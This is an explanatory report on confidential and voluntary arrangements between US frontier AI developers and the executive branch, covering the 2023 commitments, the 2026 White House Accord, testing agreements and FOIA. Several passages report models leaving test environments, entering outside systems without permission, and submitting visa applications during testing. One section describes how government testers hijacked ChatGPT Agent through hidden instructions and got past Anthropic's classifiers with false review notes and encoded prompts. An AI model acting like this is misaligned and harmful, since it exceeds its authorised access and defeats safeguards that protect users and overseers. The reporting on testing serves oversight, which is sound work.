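# Confidential arrangements between frontier AI developers and the executive branch

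## What are these arrangements, and what does it mean to bypass a legislature?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In the United States, these companies now settle many important matters directly with the executive branch, which consists of the president and the departments and agencies under the president. These matters include which models officials may examine before public release, who may use a powerful new model first, and what the armed forces may do with it. An executive arrangement is any pledge, agreement, procedure or contract between a developer and the executive branch that does not rest on a law passed for the purpose. Some of these arrangements are available to the public in full, while for others outsiders know little more than that a deal exists.

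### Making policy without a vote

In principle, Congress makes the rules and the executive carries them out. For example, Congress passes a statute on drug safety, an agency fills in the detail with regulations, and the courts check that the agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it. In practice, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) finds that the executive now dominates federal policymaking, and counts 2,441 "law-like" regulations from agencies in 2025 alone. Still, a regulation leaves a public record. It must rest on a statute, and the agency must publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

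A pledge, a memorandum or a contract can settle the same sort of question with much less formal process. A president can ask a company for a pledge, and the company can give one, without a statute. A presidential memorandum instructs the president's own subordinates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one that President Trump signed in June 2026, directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Under a contract, the government buys a product with money that Congress has already granted, and the terms of sale determine what officials may do with the product.

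Such arrangements work unusually well in AI because there are so few companies to deal with. The White House can invite half a dozen frontier developers to one meeting, and a promise from all of them comes close to a rule for the whole field. A government that wanted to change farming methods would have to reach many thousands of farmers.

The executive can also shape policy by choosing which institution decides a question. An analysis in Lawfare gives the example of copyright, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. In March 2026 the White House declined to propose legislation on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work and left the question to the courts.

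A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an order on AI and cybersecurity that fell through in May 2026 before it could be signed, after a few last-minute calls, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry and the signing ceremony had already been arranged. Companies do not always like governing by executive action. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) contrasts this approach with regulation like Europe's AI Act, and observes that firms without clear rules can end up navigating personalities and politics as much as policy.

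### The four kinds of arrangement

Commitments brokered by a president are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Seven companies made such commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the text did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The latest set is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is a one-page pact between Trump and six companies, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

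Testing agreements let a government body examine a model before and after the developer releases it. In the United States, that body is a Commerce Department centre founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in late 2026. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated them, then added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*).

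Pre-release review goes beyond testing because officials also have a say in who gets the model early. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may offer the government access to models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the detailed procedure, called the review framework, exists but remains private.

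National-security contracts set the terms on which military and intelligence agencies use a developer's models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists seven firms with recent Pentagon agreements, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. After Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court.

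A single company can have several of these arrangements at once. Google joined the 2023 commitments and the White House Accord, has a testing agreement through its DeepMind laboratory, took part in the White House talks on the review framework, and sells to the Pentagon. Each negotiation can therefore affect the others. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes developers dealing with many agencies that sometimes disagree, in talks that have included threats of export controls.

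### What "bypass" can mean

People who complain that all this bypasses Congress may have quite different things in mind.

Bypassing a legislature may mean that the executive acted with no statute at all. In Executive Order 14409, for example, Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as his authority and named no particular law. He may not have needed one, since the order compels no developer to take part and expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The complaint is then mainly that Congress never decided whether the government should be reviewing models, rather than that the president broke a rule.

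Bypassing a legislature can also mean applying a broad old statute to something its drafters never considered. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had launched days before, and the company pulled it offline (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Congress had voted on controlling goods and technology going abroad, but not on when a company may switch on an online service. Whether this counts as a bypass is debatable, because legislatures often write broad laws on purpose so that agencies can deal with things nobody has invented yet.

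The remaining complaint is that the executive acted without telling the legislature. Executive Order 14409 does not require any report to Congress. In September 2026, 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the review framework, arguing that lawmakers needed full access to it while they worked on their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Presidents do not always accept a statutory duty to report as binding. In 2017, Congress passed a law requiring 30 days' notice before the Pentagon set up a new special access program, which is a classified program with extra limits on who may know of it. Trump signed the law but said he expected to give notice in most situations "as a matter of comity", meaning as a courtesy.

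Either complaint can apply without the other. The White House Accord has no statute behind it, but any member of Congress can read it. A defence contract could rest on valid procurement law and still contain terms that no committee has seen.

### What can be secret

"Secret" also needs clarifying. At the extreme, the public may not know that an arrangement exists. The June letter to Anthropic was private, but it was hard to miss because the model became unavailable.

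More often, the government announces an arrangement but does not publish its text. For example, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes in general terms what the May 2026 agreements allow in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but does not reproduce them. The announcement says that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, but not what the government owes in return or how either side may withdraw.

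An arrangement's criteria can be secret even when its text is public. Executive Order 14409 is public, but it instructs officials to build a classified benchmark and to set the threshold at which the review applies. Only people with the right clearance can find out what that threshold is.

Even if the government published the whole review framework, including the threshold, outsiders might not know about individual decisions, such as which models had crossed the threshold, which organisations had received early access, or what officials had asked a developer to change.

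By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that remained unreleased, but that figure doesn't show what the tests found. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency on testing and evaluation.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of these items than for others. A detailed test result might show an attacker how to misuse a model, but an attacker would probably gain little from the clause on how to end an agreement. The 28 groups made a similar distinction. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but insisted that it release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The order may prevent the release of at least the standards, because the benchmark is classified.

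### Classified, confidential and unpublished

Classified information is information that an official has marked because its disclosure could damage national security. Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) sets out the main ones, which President Obama issued as Executive Order 13,526 in 2009. Officials mark information Top Secret if they can reasonably expect disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Confidential for "damage". The information must also concern a subject on a set list. The list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so a model's skill at breaking into computers fits fairly easily. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. People may see classified material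 only if they have official clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

With a small c, "confidential" means only that somebody has promised to keep the information private. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want such promises, and Executive Order 14409 offers to protect their intellectual property and limit disclosure. An official who breaks such a promise has not necessarily leaked a national secret, though the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain business information without legal authority.

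Many government documents remain unreleased even though they are neither classified nor confidential. Parts of the review framework may be among them. The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not say that the framework around it should be classified, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported simply that there was no plan to make the details public.

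### How the Freedom of Information Act works

The main legal tool for obtaining such documents is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, or FOIA, which is open to "any person", including companies. A reporter who wants the text of a testing agreement, for example, can write to the Commerce Department and describe the record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023), the department then has 20 business days to tell her whether it will comply, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and agencies often find the deadline hard to meet. If the department refuses, she can appeal within it and then sue. In court, the department must prove that it was entitled to withhold the record, and the judge decides the question afresh.

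FOIA's nine exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. An agency may use an exemption only if another law forbids disclosure or if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Barczewski (2024) explains in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* that an agency can classify a previously undisclosed record even after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part and goes document by document. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations.

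Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, probably matters most for testing agreements. Under the leading test, business information used to count as confidential if disclosing it would be likely to harm the company's competitive position or the government's ability to get such information in future. The Supreme Court replaced that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Business information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. So when officials promise a developer confidentiality, they also help the developer's information qualify for the exemption that later keeps it from the public. The exemption covers only information that comes from outside the government, so the government's own promises in an agreement,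 or a score that its own testers worked out, are less clearly covered than a developer's technical files.

The bigger gap is that FOIA applies only to agencies, not to the developers themselves, the president's immediate staff or the National Security Council. If presidential advisers negotiate a pledge, the reporter may be unable to get most of the records, whereas a deal with the Commerce Department leaves records at an agency that must respond to her requests.

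Congress formally has greater access. Agencies may not use the exemptions to withhold information from it, although they may still invoke other grounds, such as executive privilege. The executive branch reads this rule as protecting each chamber and its committees, and generally treats an individual member like a member of the public. At least one federal appeals court has read the rule more broadly.

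### Legitimacy

None of this settles whether an arrangement is legitimate. A decision is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept the decider's right to make it. A decision can be lawful or sensible and still lack legitimacy. It helps to break the idea into four questions.

In March 2026 several technology companies pledged that their new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes a speaker who said the signatories were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". The president was in the room, but the American people could act only through him or through Congress, which had not voted on the pledge.

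Just Security warns that the National Security Agency could designate models for review under a secret procedure, after which trusted partners might have privileged access indefinitely. A company excluded from that group might never learn why.

Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so no one can use the order itself to contest a decision. The Center for American Progress, which calls the administration's approach de facto licensing, wants the executive to have the power to restrict a model temporarily but objects to the lack of safeguards. It calls for mandatory disclosures, access to courts and a congressional override whenever the executive restricts a model.

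Another question is whether the arrangement produces good results. Early access might let officials find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. But officials might also miss the flaw if a major developer doesn't take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The Congressional Research Service lists all three as possible weaknesses of the voluntary design. Secrecy makes the results harder to judge, because outsiders who never see the test results cannot tell whether a review catches problems.

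## What have companies promised the White House, and have they kept their promises?

Promises to a president are the easiest of the four kinds of arrangement for outsiders to read. Researchers have also had time to check what the companies did about their 2023 commitments.

### The eight promises of July 2023

Biden's White House negotiated the first commitments with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

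The document ran to three pages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out its contents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking (this is known as red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
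3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training (a thief who copies the weights has the model);
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
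8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, and help students and workers benefit from it.

The July version of these promises applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

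The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments and no federal regulation has replaced them, so by their own wording they arguably still apply.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Trump then posted the document on Truth Social, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

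The signing followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the environment meant to contain them.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the agreement's operative text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to set up four "layers of controls and audits". The first is "robust internal controls" that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. These controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, the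 company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, it must bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The board committee may be the most useful part of this design, because executives can overrule an internal team that raises safety concerns. As Basu notes, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the company day to day. This may help less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and so can replace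 directors, including those on any independent committee.

The Accord has stronger checks on compliance than the 2023 commitments but covers fewer subjects. The 2023 text called for outsiders to test models, but not for audits of whether companies kept their promises. The Accord's four layers include nothing on watermarks, public reporting or rewards for people who find flaws, and they do not require companies to show their audit reports to the government or the public.

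The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Because they are competitors, this may raise antitrust questions. The text leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and no agency is responsible for enforcing it.

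### Who writes the standards and who checks them

The Accord had no dates. Those came from a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and is also supposed to guard against too much regulation.

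The task force's first action concerned an accident. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Within about two weeks of the signing, the executive was already asking companies to report incidents to officials, which they had not promised to do in any of the four layers.

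On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies met and agreed on deadlines. The White House published them that evening through an account on X, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By then it should also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

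Each company, rather than the government, writes its own "minimum standards", perhaps drawing on whatever the six agree at their regular meetings. The company's own team then checks its work against them, followed by an auditor the company has chosen and the company's own directors. The task force helped to set the dates and can ask about progress, but the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

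Under the Accord, AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do for their accounts. But financial auditors work to standards that the client did not write, a public board inspects the audit firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for false accounts. AI audits under the Accord have none of these safeguards. If a company adopts a weak standard, an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets it.

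### What the companies could show for 2023

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator when they found enough evidence that the company had met it. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

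The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The table shows the results for the best-known companies and which of them later signed the Accord.

| Company | Joined the 2023 commitments | Score | Signed the 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Yes |
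| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | No |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | No |
| xAI | Did not join | None | Yes |

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% at one point, but that is too high to fit the individual scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three points each, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to catch insider threats.

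A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Some signatories largely do not develop their own models, so the promise didn't fit them well. Others may have kept quiet because describing their security could help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this point, but note that at least one company had published something on each of the three practices, so the others could probably have said more.

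Secrecy is much less likely to explain the low scores on the fourth promise, to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company has good reason to advertise such a reward, since people who haven't heard of it won't send in reports. Yet the average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is probably the study's best evidence that companies broke a promise rather than keeping it in private.

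Some of the scores are too generous. The average for watermarks was 92%, partly because the researchers gave full marks to companies that make no audio or image models. Those companies accounted for four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that had the opposite effect. Meta got its point on protecting children for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

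The bigger limit is that the study could score only what companies disclosed. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. A company could also earn a point by publishing a good policy that its staff ignored, because the researchers deliberately left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. OpenAI's 83% is therefore the share of indicators for which it had published good enough evidence, and nobody outside the company can work out from it what share of its promises OpenAI kept.

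It is also hard to know whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, but they would have wanted to tell customers that anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were a better match for the text, which would mean that some of the promises described things companies already did.

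Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored a point for sharing information with the government, both for their 2024 testing agreements. Google and Microsoft have since signed such agreements too, so more companies would score a point on this promise in a new count. The data stop at the end of 2024, so scores on other promises may also have risen or fallen.

An earlier check found much the same. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and reports from outsiders. Her findings rely on the companies' own answers, a weakness the later scores share.

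Even a perfect score might not be good evidence of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores, and by September 2026 both had disclosed that their models had gone where they were not supposed to. A company that tests its models heavily and reports the results will have more accidents to disclose than one that doesn't. But a company can keep its promises to do red-teaming, publish the results and fund safety research, and still lose control of a model during a test.

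### Can reputation or the law hold a company to its word?

Defenders of voluntary promises often argue that making them in public gives them force even without a legal penalty. A company that breaks its word may lose customers and staff, and may also violate laws against deceiving consumers.

Two years after the 2023 commitments, outsiders still could not tell whether companies had kept most of them. Concern for reputation pushes companies to keep a promise only if others can tell when they break it. Weak security for model weights, for example, was unlikely to hurt a company's reputation if no one could see how secure the weights were.

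The White House is not an ideal judge of whether companies have kept their promises either, because a president who announces promises has an interest in their success. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* quotes White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson, who said in July 2024 that the administration was "grateful for the progress" companies had made. Basu reports that after the Accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. At that point, they had not hired any auditors under the Accord.

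The law on deception is stronger, at least on paper. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, even though no law had required them to make those promises. After the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, the company accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

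So a voluntary promise can become enforceable. If a developer told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a strong case, because the statement would be false and a hospital or a parent might well have relied on it.

Most of the promises to the White House are much less clear-cut. In 2023 companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy". When two members of the Wang team scored the companies separately, they disagreed about one time in four, and vague wording was one of the main reasons. A company's lawyers could use that vagueness, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise when careful readers disagree about what it meant. The Accord's phrase "robust internal controls" has the same problem. The December deadlines are clearer, because a company either has or has not hired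 an auditor by 31 December.

A company could also defend itself by arguing that it made its promise to the president and not to consumers, or that it meant to keep the promise and later changed its plans. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. As in the Facebook case, it normally has to get an order first and then catch the company breaking it, which can take years. Consumers cannot sue under the federal act, but state attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, and in many states consumers can too.

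It is also unclear whether the FTC would want to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him as one of the two officials at the head of the group. His involvement may make enforcement more likely, because he knows exactly what the companies agreed to. But to bring a case, the FTC would have to accuse a company of breaking promises that Ferguson helped arrange and the president praised. The administration had also signalled some reluctance before the Accord. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, archived by AGORA, includes a review of earlier FTC actions to see whether they hold back AI innovation.

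Investors may have a better legal claim than customers. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for false statements that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning tends to protect the company, because investors can't easily claim later that they weren't told. A specific claim about audits or safety controls could expose the company to lawsuits if it were false.

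Deception law probably gives some force to narrow, factual promises that a company repeats to its customers or investors. It gives very little to the broad promises about good conduct that make up most of both documents.

### Working with companies instead of regulating them

On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

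There are decent arguments for this approach. It is quick. The companies signed in September and had deadlines by early December, while bills for mandatory review have stalled in Congress. It is also flexible. Wang and colleagues criticize how the 2023 commitments turned out, but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim at something other than the lowest legal risk. This matters because nobody is sure yet what a good safety audit looks like. Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House.

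Critics reply that a promise without a penalty is weakest when a company's interests conflict with the public's, as they sometimes will. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), argued that morality is a poor way to regulate such a powerful technology, and perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Wang and colleagues worry that a public pledge can create the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, said of the 2023 commitments that, without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country could do was to demand that companies follow through. Even Amodei, who signed the Accord, told reporters that it was only "a start".

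The case for flexibility would be stronger if outsiders could learn from the results. If six companies try six kinds of safety control, somebody has to compare them, but each company's board will see only its own company's reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish an account of what it did about each promise six months after making it. For the Accord, those accounts would be due at the end of March 2027. The White House's published deadlines do not include one for such a report.

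## What do agreements to test models before release give the government and the public?

Under a testing agreement, government scientists examine the model themselves and can start before its release. The White House Accord instead has each company pick and pay the auditor who checks its controls. Officials learn a good deal from testing, but the public depends on what officials and companies choose to disclose.

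### From access to release

A testing agreement can be a memorandum of understanding, a document stating what two sides intend to do. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda as not legally binding. If a developer withheld a model, CAISI could complain but probably could not sue.

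Testers first need access to the models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 memoranda set up a framework for the government to receive major new models both before and after release. Testers may need more than one version of a model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters, called classifiers, that block harmful questions and answers. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a bank's computers may still be able to explain it. Testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed to check this, and developers frequently supply one. They also need the version that customers will use, to find out how easily a criminal could get past the safeguards.

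Some of the tests are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal step by step, such as breaking into a practice computer. Experts also question the model by hand. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, the American institute gave it 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best of the comparison models solved 35%.

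Staff from other agencies can also take part, and NIST says they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across government. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters for subjects like nuclear weapons, where the correct answer to a test question may be secret.

CAISI then tells the developer what it found. Under the 2024 memoranda, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The developer decides which suggestions to adopt and whether and when to release the model. NIST's two announcements don't specify who may publish the results, and they don't mention any power to delay a release. The review framework led by the National Security Agency is a separate procedure.

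Developers have reasons to take part. They get free help from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no company does. They can also tell customers that the government has tested their product. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI, which suggests it sees testing as more than a burden.

### What the public can read

The public has NIST's announcements of the American agreements but not their texts. The 2024 memoranda have changed since OpenAI and Anthropic signed them. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said in May 2026 that both partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated the agreements to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

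Outsiders can compare only the announcements of the old and new agreements, not their terms. In 2024 NIST wrote about evaluating safety risks and finding ways to reduce them, and named the British institute as a close partner. In May 2026, when CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST wrote about national security and international competition, and did not mention Britain. This suggests a change in priorities, though the announcements are weak evidence of what the agreements contain.

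The Congressional Research Service noted a lack of public transparency on testing and the absence of some frontier developers from the earlier agreements. The addition of three more developers in May narrowed the gap in coverage. But NIST did not promise to publish results when it announced the additions, so the lack of transparency probably remains.

Even background material on the agreements has become harder to find. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had removed documentation on its testing agreements. He asked for a justification by 1 September (Khanna 2026).

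The public at first got test results even though the government had no duty to publish them. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes released joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1. Each report named the model, described the tests and gave scores. The reports came out because both institutes wanted to publish them, but nothing in the agreements as NIST describes them would have stopped the government from changing its mind.

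### The British route

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The British government has published more of its agreements with AI developers than the US government has. It has released the full text of memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). But these mostly cover economic cooperation, including the use of AI in public services and science. They are not legally binding, and they describe work with UK AISI in general terms. OpenAI's memorandum, for example, calls for the company and the institute to share more technical information about models' capabilities and security risks.

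The published British memoranda do not set out how long before release UK AISI gets a model, which version it gets, or whether the developer can object to a report. Any such terms are in working arrangements that UK AISI has not published. Americans have a rough official description of testing but no memorandum to read.

UK AISI has also published results in a form that protects developers. In May 2024 it reported on five models already on the market, identifying each by a colour instead of its name. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Readers could learn that the problem was industry-wide, but a hospital choosing between two products could not tell which was safer. The joint reports later that year were more useful for such comparisons because they named the models.

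### What the testers found

The best-documented successes date from 2025. One involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first because other protections stood in the way. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

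In another case, American and British testers got past the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons and similar dangers. One method was to add false notes saying that a human had already reviewed the content, a flaw that Anthropic fixed. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation in a form that the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic said this led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because patching that one trick would not have been enough.

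In the third case, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers materials that ordinary attackers lack, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models without safeguards. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some of these in its software and retrained its filters to catch others.

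These cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious problems that a developer's own staff missed. They also support testing after release as well as before, since CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent when it was already in use.

The published accounts are weaker evidence about how well the system works overall. Nearly all the detail comes from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. The government's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the work led to "concrete security improvements" but identifies no flaw and refers readers to the companies' posts. A company is likely to write about a flaw after fixing it, but has much less reason to do so if it decided that a fix was too expensive or released the model before the fix was ready. The public has a detailed account of only a few of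 CAISI's more than 40 evaluations.

### An order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409 (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). One of them was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and share its findings within the government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

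The pause drew objections from both parties. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported giving the National Security Agency a role, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security holes in its models.

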